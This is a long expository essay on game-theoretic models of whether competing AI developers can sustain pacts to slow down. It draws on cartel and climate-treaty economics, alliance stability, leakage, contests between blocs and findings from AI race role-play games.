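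These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real companies. A discount rate of 3 means that profits one time unit away count for only 5 percent as much as profits today, which is extreme impatience if the unit is a year. Halving the rate to 1.5 raises the longest tolerable lag to about 1.4 units. This limit also depends on the hazard. It is only 0.20 units at a hazard of 0.7, and there is no limit above the upper cutoff, where the danger deters cheating even without punishment. Joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag, so quick detection makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator working inside each company could shorten the lag.

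The assumption that hidden models affect nothing until deployment is doubtful for AI, because a developer can use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Its secret lead would then grow faster, and the tolerable lag would be shorter. But an unreleased model could also cause a disaster inside the company, and a developer tempted to cheat would have more reason to keep the pact if it took that risk seriously.

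Other assumptions favour cooperation more clearly. Both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and agree on it. If real developers disagreed, one might think it was pacing while its rival saw a breach, and a grim trigger would turn that honest disagreement into a permanent race. The model also has only two firms, which are equally able, and larger pacts raise further problems. A disaster hurts both firms equally, whoever causes it. Neither firm can win outright, so there is always time to punish a cheat. On the other hand, the firms cannot raise the threshold faster by moving chips and researchers into safety work, as real developers could.

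### When stopping is permanent

Firms can threaten to resume racing only if they are able to resume. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms develop at full speed until they stop for good, so neither can make this threat. The danger in this model comes from pushing the frontier forward, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, restraint arises without any threat. At some level of capability, the danger of going further outweighs the extra profit even for a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that reaches this level knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. So neither firm goes beyond it, but competition can push them well past the point where a single firm would have stopped.

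In one of the paper's examples, firms compete for market share while the hazard grows exponentially. Under one set of parameters, a firm whose rival never started would stop after about 1.9 time units, at a 44 percent risk of disaster. In one equilibrium, two competing firms both continue to about 3.5 units, and their risk is 78 percent.

Delayed news makes this worse. Suppose a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. A firm that stops first loses ground while its rival races on, and the danger continues. If the average delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. In the paper's numerical example, this requires an average delay of more than 15 time units, compared with 0.61 in the pacing example. The two figures are not directly comparable, but one reason for the difference is that these firms are much more patient,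 with a discount rate of 0.1. With faster news, both firms eventually stop, but each would rather stop second, so they hold out for a while. They have less to gain from holding out as the delay gets shorter.

Doubts about the rival can be even more damaging. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be a type that would never stop, perhaps because its managers do not believe in the danger. With the same parameters and an average delay of two time units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, the firms may stop together at once or race forever. Above 17 percent, racing forever becomes less likely as trust grows, and at 50 percent two rational firms race forever at most 4 percent of the time. These thresholds are low because patient firms value survival highly, so they are a poor guide to how much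 trust real developers would need.

Faster detection can destroy cooperation. If each firm gives its rival an 8 percent chance of being rational, they can agree to stop together when the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 time units. With a shorter delay, each is tempted to keep racing until it confirms that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Restraint becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.56 units, which is short enough for a firm to risk stopping first. If stopping is irreversible, modest improvements in monitoring could therefore do harm between rivals that barely trust each other.

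The result also depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh consider a variation in which a permanent background risk remains. The rate at which risk grows with further progress then restrains the firms, and a high but constant risk does not restrain them at all. Firms that already face severe danger have little future left to protect, so they lose less by increasing it.

Most real slowdowns would be reversible, since a company that pauses training keeps its chips and staff. Fudenberg and Koh note that the ceiling on capabilities no longer holds when slowdowns can be reversed. Threats to resume racing could help companies stop before reaching the ceiling, but they could also sustain races that go beyond it.

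### Reports between rivals who see each other poorly

Developers can also talk while a pact is running, and exchanging reports may help them detect breaches. Economists have studied this kind of communication mostly in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high and are then tempted to undercut one another in secret, much as developers are tempted to race in secret.

*On Communication and Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2016) analyzes firms that cannot see their rivals' prices or sales. Under certain conditions, these firms can come close to perfect collusion if they exchange unverifiable reports, but always fall well short of it if they do not communicate. In a later paper, Awaya and Krishna find that communication helps in this way when each player's private information is very noisy but is strongly correlated with the other players' information when everyone cooperates, and less so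 when someone cheats.

Firms' reports of their own sales can expose a cheat even if nobody can verify them. Suppose that each of two firms has high sales in half of all months. When both keep the agreed price, their sales are high or low together 90 percent of the time. When one secretly undercuts the other, their sales match only half the time. Neither firm can detect cheating from its own sales alone, because a bad month is equally common either way. But if both report their sales, the reports will match in 90 percent of months when both firms keep the agreed price and tell the truth. A cheat can't predict its rival's report, so its own report matches only half the time, whatever it says. If the firms start a price war after a mismatch, a cheat faces one five times as often as a firm that keeps the agreed price. A firm that keeps the agreed price also gains nothing by lying about its sales,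 since a lie would usually cause a mismatch.

AI developers would need private information with the same property. Sales might provide it for models already on the market, because an unexpectedly good product takes customers from its rivals. But developers can't learn anything from sales about a model still in training, so reports based on sales would not shorten the lag before deployment.

Firms can also communicate through a third party. Rahman (2014) shows in *The Power of Communication* that firms can collude through secret monitoring and infrequent coordination, even in a market where earlier theorists had thought collusion impossible. He notes that a trade association could easily carry the messages.

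Genesove and Mullin, in *Rules Communication and Collusion*, studied an example of such talk in detailed notes from the weekly meetings of the Sugar Institute, a cartel of American sugar refiners. The refiners standardized their business practices to make price cuts easier to see, but did not fix prices or output. They used the meetings to interpret the agreement, explain actions that others might mistake for cheating, and decide whether someone had cheated. Developers that agreed to pace themselves would face similar questions, such as whether a new training method fell under a limit written without that method in mind.

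### Forgiving a breach

Developers who can talk after a breach, however, can also agree to overlook it. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, argue that this makes a grim trigger implausible, because the punishment hurts the innocent player as well as the cheat. In the pacing example, two firms that have just started racing as punishment expect 0.345 each. If they are still close to the threshold, each could get nearly 0.40 by forgetting the breach and pacing again. A firm that expects to be forgiven has little reason to keep the pact.

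Farrell and Maskin therefore look for agreements that survive renegotiation. They call an agreement weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to follow one course when another course within the same agreement would leave both better off. So punishing a cheat must not leave the other player worse off than keeping the pact would.

The prisoner's dilemma allows such a punishment. After a breach, the cheat holds back for one generation while its victim races, and then both return to restraint. During that generation, the cheat's payoff is 0.8 and the victim's is 7.2, so the victim has no reason to waive the punishment. The cheat accepts the punishment because refusing would only restart it. This works if δ is above 0.52, the same threshold as for the grim trigger. The punishment is also less dangerous than a permanent race, although one developer still races, with a 20 percent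 risk of disaster.

Similarly, in the pacing equilibrium where speeds depend only on current positions, neither firm has to carry out a threat it would rather drop. If one firm slips slightly ahead, it waits while the other races to catch up, and then both pace again.

Renegotiation usually still allows cooperation, but it restricts how players can enforce it. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every two-player game has an efficient renegotiation-proof equilibrium if the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019), in *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"*, find an error in one of Farrell and Maskin's proofs and correct it by making the conditions slightly stricter.

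Pacts that divide the gains very unevenly are harder to sustain. Farrell and Maskin find that when two firms compete on price, an agreement that maximizes their joint profits survives renegotiation only if each firm gets at least about 32 percent of them. A firm with a smaller share has so little to lose that its partner cannot punish it without also losing out. The exact minimum depends on the kind of competition, but a laggard that gains almost nothing from an AI pact would pose the same problem.

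Another remedy is to make later talks difficult. *Do Meetings in Smoke-Filled Rooms Facilitate Collusion?* (McCutcheon 1997) argues that the Sherman Act, which bans US competitors from discussing prices, may have helped firms to collude. If meetings are costly but not too costly, firms will meet to set up an agreement but may not meet again to forgive a breach, so the threat of a price war stays credible. By the same logic, developers might keep a pact better if they could not easily reopen it. But they would also lose the chance to clear up misunderstandings, which the sugar refiners spent much of their time doing.

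There is little evidence so far that talk weakens enforcement. In the experiment reported in *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion* (Cooper and Kühn, 2014), players colluded more when they could renegotiate. Promises to collude helped, but credible threats to punish cheating, made in advance, helped most. Players who had to choose from a limited set of messages made no such threats, even though the set allowed them to. A developer's pledge may therefore work better if the developer states in its own words what it will do if a rival breaks the pact.

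Real cartels have often punished cheating more mildly than the theory requires. When sugar refiners cheated, the others retaliated only to a limited extent. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed many empirical studies and concluded that many cartels survive, although economists had often expected the temptation to cheat to destroy them. But a sugar refiner that reacted too mildly lost some sales for a few weeks and could respond more harshly later, whereas a developer that forgave a secret training run might never catch up.

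## How large an alliance can hold together

Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model has two firms, so any pact must include both. With six developers, one can stay outside while the other five hold back, getting much of the safety their restraint provides without slowing down itself. Since every developer would like to free-ride in this way, an alliance may stop growing long before it includes them all.

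### A test that began with cartels

The usual test of whether an alliance can last comes from *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983). They studied an industry in which some firms form a cartel and set the price, while the others sell as much as they like at that price. The cartel has to produce less to keep the price up, so outsiders earn more than members. George Stigler had noticed the same problem with mergers in 1950, when he wrote that a merger's promoter can expect from each firm "almost every encouragement, in fact, except participation".

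A cartel is stable if no member would earn more by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would earn more by joining (external stability). If the industry has a finite number of identical firms, at least one stable cartel exists. It can be found by starting with a cartel of one firm and letting others join one at a time, for as long as the next firm gains by joining. When no other firm wants to join, the cartel is externally stable. It is also internally stable, because the last firm to join would lose by leaving.

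In d'Aspremont and colleagues' example, the only stable cartel size is three in any industry with four or more firms. If six firms would each earn a profit of 100 without a cartel, each member of a three-firm cartel earns 106.7 and each outsider earns 113.8. A member that left would earn only 105.8, because its extra output would lower the price, and an outsider that joined would earn 112.5. No firm gains by switching, although each would earn 133.3 if all six formed a cartel.

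No cartel is stable if its firms are so small that one firm leaving has no effect on the price. Frontier developers are few and large, so each departure would matter, which helps an alliance hold together.

In the early 1990s economists applied the test to environmental treaties. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with every other country. Carraro and Siniscalco's *Strategies for the international protection of the environment* (1993) required a treaty to be stable and to leave its members better off than they would be without one. Such treaties exist in their model, but only a fraction of the countries join. Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) emphasized that no third party can enforce a treaty. It found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource, whether the game is played once or repeatedly.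 According to a review by Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), stable treaties in these models typically have two or three members, and never more than four in the most common version.

### Six developers

A simple treaty model in *Global Climate Cooperation without Sanctions* (Okada, 2022) carries over easily to AI. Suppose there are six developers, and each one that holds back gives up 7 but makes all six safer, which is worth 3 to each of them. A developer that holds back alone loses 4 overall, so without an alliance they all race and get 0.

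The members of an alliance decide together and hold back only if each of them gains. With s members, each gains 3s − 7 by holding back, which is positive once s is at least 3. Two members would lose 1 each, so an alliance of two does not hold back.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves gets | An outsider that joins gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
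| 4 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 11 |
| 6 | 11 | – | 15 | – |

An alliance of three is stable. A member that leaves gets 0 instead of 2, because the other two stop holding back. An outsider that joins gets 5 instead of 9. Larger alliances fail the internal test because a member that leaves saves 7 and loses only the 3 that its own restraint was worth to it. The stable size is therefore the smallest whole number above 7/3, or in general above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit to each developer. The six developers get 33 in total, half of the 66 they would get if all held back.

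When restraint is more valuable, the stable alliance is smaller, because fewer developers are needed to make an alliance worthwhile and more of them can stay outside without stopping it. Economists call this the paradox of international agreements. If the benefit rises from 3 to 5, the stable size falls to two, the smallest whole number above 7/5. The two members get 3 each and the four outsiders get 10 each, for a total of 46, a third of the 138 available. All six developers join only if the benefit is low. At a benefit of 1.3, an alliance of six is stable, but each member gains just 0.8.

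The example also leaves open which three developers join. There are 20 possible alliances of three, and each developer would rather stay outside and get a payoff of 9 than join and get 2. As in the game of Chicken, a developer benefits from announcing early and convincingly that it will never join. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because one developer joining alone changes nothing. Talk can help three developers form an alliance, but it also gives each of them a chance to announce that it won't join.

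These small numbers depend on the models' assumptions. Okada notes that Larry Karp and Leo Simon found other cost and benefit functions under which large alliances are stable. Differences between members can also produce large alliances, though not always useful ones. In one treaty model that Grabisch and colleagues describe, large stable treaties form only if they include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution, and these countries contribute little. The number of companies that sign an AI pact might likewise be a poor measure of how much restraint it produces.

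### Requiring everyone to join

Many treaties take effect only after a minimum number of countries ratify them. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) reports that almost all environmental treaties set such a minimum, though little is known about how well it works.

Suppose the pact in the example takes effect only if all six developers join. A developer that refuses can no longer free-ride, because its refusal leaves everyone with 0. If the other five join, the developer gets 11 by joining too. If any of them refuses, the developer gets 0 whether or not it joins. Joining is therefore never worse than refusing and sometimes much better.

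*Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) models countries that choose the minimum number of members before deciding whether to join. In equilibrium, this minimum participation clause sustains a treaty that some countries stay out of. In the six-developer example, everyone would vote to require all six. A minimum of five would produce an average payoff of only 9.2, since the five members would get 8 each and the outsider 15.

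But requiring all six developers to join gives each one a veto. If one will never join, the other five do better to lower the minimum to five and get 8 each. A developer that would have joined can then pretend it never will, hoping the others will lower the minimum for its benefit.

The clause is even weaker once the pact is running. If a member leaves, the other five get 8 each by carrying on and 0 by dissolving the pact, so they would rather carry on than punish the leaver. A member who expects this can leave and get 15 instead of 11. This is the same renegotiation problem with more players. The clause can persuade developers to join, but it keeps them in only if they have bound themselves to dissolve the pact when someone leaves.

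Grabisch and colleagues find that an exit cost, which a member bears if it leaves, can increase the size of a stable treaty. They cite Canada leaving the Kyoto Protocol and the United States leaving the Paris Agreement as examples of withdrawal. In the six-developer example, any exit cost above 4 keeps members in the full alliance. But an outsider still loses 4 by joining an alliance of three or more, so the exit cost works only on existing members.

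A company can also make its own promise conditional. According to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. If all six developers made that promise, and each meant all of the other five, this would have the same effect as a clause requiring everyone. Conditions that are vague about who counts as "near the frontier" leave more room to argue over whether they have been met.

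### Paying others to join

If a fourth developer joined an alliance of three, each existing member would get 5 instead of 2, a total gain of 9, while the newcomer would lose 4. The existing members could transfer 4 to the newcomer to cover its loss and still be better off.

The three founders could even bring in all three outsiders. An outsider that expects the other five to hold back needs 15 to join, which is 4 more than a member of the full alliance gets. If each founder pays 4 to one newcomer, the founders end up with 7 each instead of 2. But a founder that left would get 15, so the payments work only if the founders have bound themselves to stay. If all six were free to leave, they would need 15 each, or 90 in total, and the full alliance produces only 66. Carraro and Siniscalco likewise conclude that payments among members can expand a treaty, even to include every country, but only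 with some form of commitment.

A developer that commits to the alliance as a founder gets 7, while one that joins later gets 15, so each developer would rather be paid to join later than be a founder.

Developers could compensate each other with technology instead of money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which a laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcement. But when the rewards of being ahead are high, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large. The leader must also give up part of its lead, and its investors may object to that more than to a cash payment.

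In *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, Kapelko (2026) proposes a voluntary, self-funding scheme. An intermediary would find laboratories that could usefully share computing power, data or research findings, and charge a fee on each deal. Such deals speed up AI development, so the fee would equal the extra harm expected from the acceleration. The fees would fund alignment research, which is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

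Two laboratories that have met through the intermediary might make their next deal without it. To deter this, the intermediary excludes any laboratory it catches. Suppose a deal is worth 20 to each laboratory, there is one deal per period, and the two split a fee of 10. A laboratory that goes around the intermediary once saves its fee of 5 but loses its net gain of 15 in every later period. If it values a payoff in the next period at more than a quarter of the same payoff now, it should keep paying.

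The scheme leaves laboratories free to race, and it assumes that fierce competitors want to share computing power and data. It also depends on the fee going to research that makes AI safer without making it more capable. Kapelko shows that if the research does too much of both, more deals do not solve the problem.

### Asking for less

A less demanding pact can attract more members. *Modesty pays* (Finus, 2004) attributes the small size of stable treaties to a sharp increase in the incentive to free-ride. One response in the later literature is to set a treaty's target below what would be best for its members jointly.

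The six-developer example cannot show this, because each developer either holds back or doesn't. Suppose instead that each chooses how many units of restraint to provide. Each unit adds 1 to every developer's payoff, and providing q units lowers the provider's own payoff by q²/2. A developer acting alone provides 1 unit. In an alliance of s developers that maximizes its members' joint payoff, each member provides s units. The largest stable alliance of this kind has three members. Compared with having no alliance, each member gains 2 and each of the three outsiders gains 6, an average of 4 per developer.

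If the alliance asks for only 40 percent of the extra restraint, each member of a full alliance provides 3 units rather than 6. All six stay, and each gains 8. Each would gain 12.5 from a full alliance with the most ambitious target, but that alliance would fall apart. In both stable alliances a member is exactly indifferent between staying and leaving, so a slightly lower target would be safer. For developers, the more modest pact might require a short delay for testing before each release instead of a cap on research.

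### Joining in stages

All the models so far let developers decide only once whether to join. Okada blames this assumption for the small alliances in these models and replaces it with negotiation over many rounds. In each round, outsiders decide whether to join. Old and new members then vote on how to share the gains, and the larger alliance forms only if the vote is unanimous. A country that joins can never leave.

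If the countries are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins in the first round. Suppose one country refuses. If the others then form no alliance, the refusal has only delayed the full alliance. If they form an alliance without it, they know that it will join in the next round, and they must expect that later bargain to give them more than waiting would have. The country that refused therefore gets less.

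Okada's other result does not require patience. It applies if admitting any outsider raises the combined payoff of that outsider and the members. The alliance then grows until it includes everyone, which takes at most n − 1 rounds for n countries. In the six-developer example, the condition holds from the third member on, so there is always enough to compensate the newcomer. The sixth developer's entry, for instance, raises the combined payoff from 55 to 66.

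Both results assume that an alliance can enforce its agreements. Okada warns that when economists call a treaty self-enforcing, they usually mean only that countries would choose to join it, and they assume that some unspecified mechanism will then make members comply. This is a large gap for AI developers, who may find joining a pact easier than not breaking it in secret.

The ban on leaving matters as well. If members can leave, there is still an equilibrium in which everyone joins at once, but the alliance no longer has to grow, and a small one can last forever. Okada argues that politics, reputation and a sense of obligation make it hard for countries to leave treaties, even though some have done so. A company's reputation might have a similar effect, although a company is accountable to far fewer people than a country is.

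Okada also advises against ultimatums and deadlines, because a country is more willing to refuse if it does not expect further talks. Developers may face a deadline anyway, because they have little time for several rounds of negotiation if they think the next year will settle the race.

Staged entry also appears in proposals for AI treaties between states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China govern the agreement at first, with the option of adding other powerful states later. Keeping the governing group small is meant to let it respond quickly.

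### What the others do when someone leaves

The alliances in the examples are small because of the assumption that when a member leaves, the others keep the alliance going if they still gain from it. Other theories of stability make different assumptions, and some predict that all six developers can stay together.

An agreement is in the core if no group of players could break away and make all its members better off. Whether a group would gain by leaving depends on what the remaining players do. In the 1990s, the economists Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens assumed that the agreement would dissolve and the remaining players would each act alone. In the six-developer example, a developer that left by itself would then get 0. Five that left together would get 8 each, four would get 5, and three would get 2. Each developer gets 11 in the full alliance, which is more than any of these, so the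 full alliance is in the core.

But if one developer left, the other five would each lose 8 by dissolving the alliance, so it is unclear why they would do it. One answer depends on where the danger comes from. In the example, each developer's restraint adds the same amount of safety whatever the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm. If six developers faced that kind of danger, five of them would gain nothing by holding back while the sixth raced ahead. They would start racing again even if they had never threatened to, and a developer considering leaving would expect this and stay.

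The same feature would make every smaller alliance worthless, so a single refusal would prevent any restraint. The real danger probably lies somewhere between these cases. Several careless developers are likely to be more dangerous than one, but restraint by developers who are behind does little to reduce the danger from a reckless leader.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed a different standard, coalition-proof equilibrium, in 1987. Under this standard, a joint move by a group counts only if no part of the group would then want to make a further move of its own. If the three outsiders all joined the alliance of three, they would get 11 each instead of 9. But each would then do better to stay outside after all and get 15, so the joint move fails and the alliance of three is coalition-proof.

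Nobody joining is not a coalition-proof outcome, because three developers could join together and get a payoff of 2 each, and none of them would want to back out. By this standard, developers that can talk to one another will form an alliance of three, but not one of six. If the alliance cannot bind its members at all, racing is the dominant strategy for each of them, and the only coalition-proof outcome is that everyone races.

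Theories of farsighted stability assume that a player considers everything that would follow its own move. Under Michael Chwe's influential 1994 definition, a group does not deviate if the moves that follow might leave it no better off than before. Debraj Ray and Rajiv Vohra later objected that some definitions let a departing group dictate the payoffs of the players it leaves behind. In their theory, the remaining players decide for themselves.

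Suppose one of the six developers considers leaving the alliance, and developers leave one at a time. An alliance of three holds together, as before. In an alliance of four, a member gets 5, but it gets 9 if it leaves and the other three continue, so somebody leaves. In an alliance of five, a member gets 8. It expects that if it leaves, one more member will follow, leaving an alliance of three and giving it 9, so somebody leaves. A member of the full alliance gets 11. If it left, the alliance would shrink to three and it would get 9, so it stays.

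| What the leaver expects the other five to do | What it gets by leaving | Does the alliance of six hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on holding back | 15 | No |
| Leave one by one until three remain | 9 | Yes |
| Dissolve the alliance | 0 | Yes |

Foresight does not always lead to a full alliance. With five developers, an alliance of all five would shrink to three. With seven, six would hold together and the seventh would stay outside. Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2018), in *International Environmental Agreements*, find the same pattern in treaties: farsighted countries can sustain much larger treaties than in the older models, though not always the best one. In a companion paper, *International environmental agreements: coordinated action under foresight*, whole groups can join or leave together, and the stable treaties are always efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for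 some countries without being worse for others. If groups could move together in the six-developer example, the three outsiders could join as a group, and an alliance of three would no longer last.

The table covers only the final outcome, but a developer that leaves also benefits while the alliance is falling apart. Suppose one developer leaves in each generation of models. The first to leave gets 15, then 12, and then 9 in every later generation, compared with 11 in every generation if it had stayed. It is better off staying only if it values a payoff in the next generation at least 76 percent as much as one now. If the others instead dissolve the alliance after one generation, this threshold falls to 27 percent. A large alliance therefore depends on all its members believing that the others will respond to a departure quickly and severely. Members can discuss how they would respond before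 anyone is tempted to leave, and a plan they have agreed on in advance is easier to believe than one they would have to improvise.

### How much of this theory covers AI developers

There is very little work on how many AI developers could form a stable alliance. Most models of restraint have two players, so any departure ends the pact. They therefore build in Chander and Tulkens's assumption, the most favourable one for cooperation. This is true of both the pacing model and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers agreements between states. The paper measures an agreement's stability by how much the first state to break it would improve its chance of winning the race. By that standard, an agreement based on verification is probably more stable, because verification makes it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

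Work on coalitions that mentions AI is often about something other than alliances among developers. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), for example, applies stability tests, including the core, to groups of AI agents rather than to the companies that build them.

*The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, assumes that membership of a safety scheme becomes more valuable as the scheme covers a larger share of frontier AI capacity, so companies join willingly once coverage passes a threshold. If membership costs a company 0.3, an honest member expects to lose another 0.05 to mistaken fines, and membership is worth 0.8 times the share covered, the threshold is 44 percent. This reverses the free-rider problem, because each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest. However, the result depends on the benefits going to members, whereas a lower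 risk of catastrophe benefits everyone.

Gan's model includes three or more competing laboratories, but it only compares restraint by one laboratory with a rule that binds them all. In the baseline with three laboratories, one that slows down alone reduces risk by 27 percent as much as the same rule would if it bound all three. A voluntary pledge by all three to follow the rule would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. Gan does not calculate what two of the three could achieve together, or whether the third would have any reason to join them.

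## Rivals who stay outside the alliance

In the six-developer example, three developers hold back and the other three carry on as before. Real outsiders might speed up instead, because they can take the slower developers' customers, hire their impatient researchers and buy the chips they no longer need. Leakage is the part of an alliance's safety gain that disappears because outsiders speed up in response. Climate economists use the same word for emissions that move abroad when one group of countries cuts its own.

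### What leakage does to an alliance

In the example, a developer that holds back gives up 7 and makes all six developers better off by 3 each. Suppose developers outside the six will never join, perhaps because they are in another country. If they speed up enough to cancel half of each member's contribution, each member's restraint is worth only 1.5 to each of the six. Members of a four-developer alliance would then lose 1 each by holding back, while members of a five-developer alliance would gain 0.5 each, so the smallest workable alliance grows from three members to five.

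| Leakage | Value of one member's restraint to each developer | Smallest workable alliance | Gain per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 2.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Above 61% | Below 1.17 | None | – |

Above about 61 percent, even all six developers together would lose by holding back.

The constant leakage rate is a simplification, because outsiders might ignore a small alliance but respond strongly to a large one. They might even slow down if they had been racing only to keep up or had been learning from the leaders' work.

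Leakage also depends on the size of the alliance if the outsiders are among the six. Suppose the six are the only developers, and each outsider cancels 30 percent of the alliance's safety gain. Alliances of three or four are then useless. But a developer that leaves the full alliance now gets 10.5 instead of 15, because its own acceleration cancels 30 percent of the safety gain from the other five. It would get 11 by staying, so it leaves only if speeding up earns it more than an extra 0.5. Leakage can therefore help hold a full alliance together, even though it makes every partial one harder to sustain.

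### Joining forces against a rival

Developers can also pool their resources in an alliance to beat a competitor they all fear. Esteban and Sákovics (2003), in *Olson VS. Coase*, show why such an alliance may not benefit its members. They consider temporary alliances, like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, whose members know they will be opponents again after they win.

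In one version of the model, three equally strong contestants compete for a prize worth 1. Each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and an effort of r costs r²/2. For developers, effort would mean the money, chips and staff they put into the race. If all three compete separately, each makes an effort of 0.47 and expects a payoff of 0.222.

Now suppose two of them fight the third together and then, if they win, fight each other for the prize. Each would put 0.125 of effort into the second fight, so reaching it is worth only 0.375 to each. With less to win, each ally cuts its effort in the first fight to 0.22, while the outsider raises its own to 0.50. The allies win only 46 percent of the time.

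The allies have two problems, the later fight and the temptation to let the other do the work. The model's formulas can separate them:

| Arrangement | Chance that the allies win | Payoff to each ally | Payoff to the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alliance | – | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| Allies fight over the prize afterwards | 46% | 0.151 | 0.412 |
| Allies share the prize, but each chooses its own effort | 50% | 0.219 | 0.375 |
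| Allies share the prize and agree on their efforts | 59% | 0.232 | 0.293 |

Agreeing to share the prize removes most of the loss, but the alliance benefits its members only if they can also hold each other to an agreed level of effort. The outsider gains in every case. Esteban and Sákovics find that when allies must fight each other later, no distribution of strength among three contestants makes both potential allies want an alliance. Similar interests do not help unless they are identical.

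Later work finds exceptions. In *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021), each ally's effort can make the other's more productive, as when one company has plenty of chips and another has better researchers. If this effect is moderate, the contestants form two alliances of similar size, and all of them do better than without alliances. If it is too weak, members leave, and if it is too strong, everyone joins the same alliance and still has to fight over the prize. *The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) shows that limited budgets can also make an alliance worthwhile, provided the limits are neither too tight nor too loose. A shortage of chips might act as such a limit.

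These payoffs leave out the danger to everyone else, which depends on how hard each side races. In the case where the allies fight later, each ally at first cuts its effort by more than half. But the outsider races slightly harder, and if the allies win, they fight each other with an effort of 0.50 each, more than any of the three exerts without an alliance. A pact among American developers to beat China could follow the same course, with their rivalry returning when their systems are most powerful.

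Two blocs of similar strength may also be dangerous because, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, rivals that know they are evenly matched cut their precautions most when a small lead is likely to decide the race. An alliance that turns a race among many developers into an even contest between two blocs could therefore make its members more careful towards one another but less careful overall.

### Blocs in role-play exercises

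No race between AI blocs has yet run to its end, so some researchers have asked people to act one out. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game with four teams, usually the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country. Each turn, the teams negotiate, choose policies and assign researchers to projects, some of them secret. The teams race to build "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did.

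*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes what three organisers observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Blocs typically formed along national lines. Players representing China and its company often sat together and planned as a single team without being told to. The American company usually sided with its government too, but it wanted favours in return and acted without its government's knowledge more often than the Chinese company did.

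Within a bloc, governments sometimes ended the rivalry between companies by nationalising them or partnering with them. Relations between the blocs often got worse. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, usually because it feared the winner would dominate it. Theft of AI models and research secrets was also common. Sometimes a theft in the final turn let both sides finish together. The organiser then rolled dice to decide whether each finished system was safe, and one unsafe system was enough for a bad ending.

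Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly. The organiser then asked each team in secret whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity was not. In almost every game, the organiser offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the chance to wait. No team delayed because of safety concerns, even though many players knew about the dangers and had spent the game urging others to take them seriously. Some games went better because the players had paused development before anyone reached that stage.

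This is weak evidence about how often such things would happen. The three organisers designed the game, ran it, decided the results of the players' actions and helped to write the paper. They had completed record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper reports most patterns with words such as "often" rather than with counts. Most players were young, educated Europeans and North Americans, so the game's portrayal of the Chinese government is largely Western. Players lost nothing real by deploying an unsafe system, and a player near the end of a game may just want to see what happens.

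The rules also encouraged a race. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020) made research talent scarce to create tension between the teams. They cite evidence that people who act out a conflict predict its outcome much better than people who only think about it. That evidence supports role-play as a method, but not this game's predictions. The exercises are more useful for finding problems that a simple model omits, such as an outsider that responds to an alliance by attacking it.

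### Benefits reserved for members

An outsider in the six-developer example loses 4 by joining an alliance of three or more. If members received a benefit worth more than 4 that outsiders could not get, every outsider would want to join and no member would want to leave. With leakage of 50 percent, the benefit would have to exceed 5.5.

The best-known plan of this kind is the economist William Nordhaus's climate club. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) proposes that member countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff is the same percentage on all goods, however much carbon was emitted in making them, because its purpose is to make countries join.

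Nordhaus estimates what the United States would gain or lose each year if the other rich countries had joined and the carbon price were $25 a ton:

| Tariff on non-members | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2 billion | $7.0 billion | −$8.2 billion |
| 4% | $35.5 billion | −$8.6 billion | $44.1 billion |

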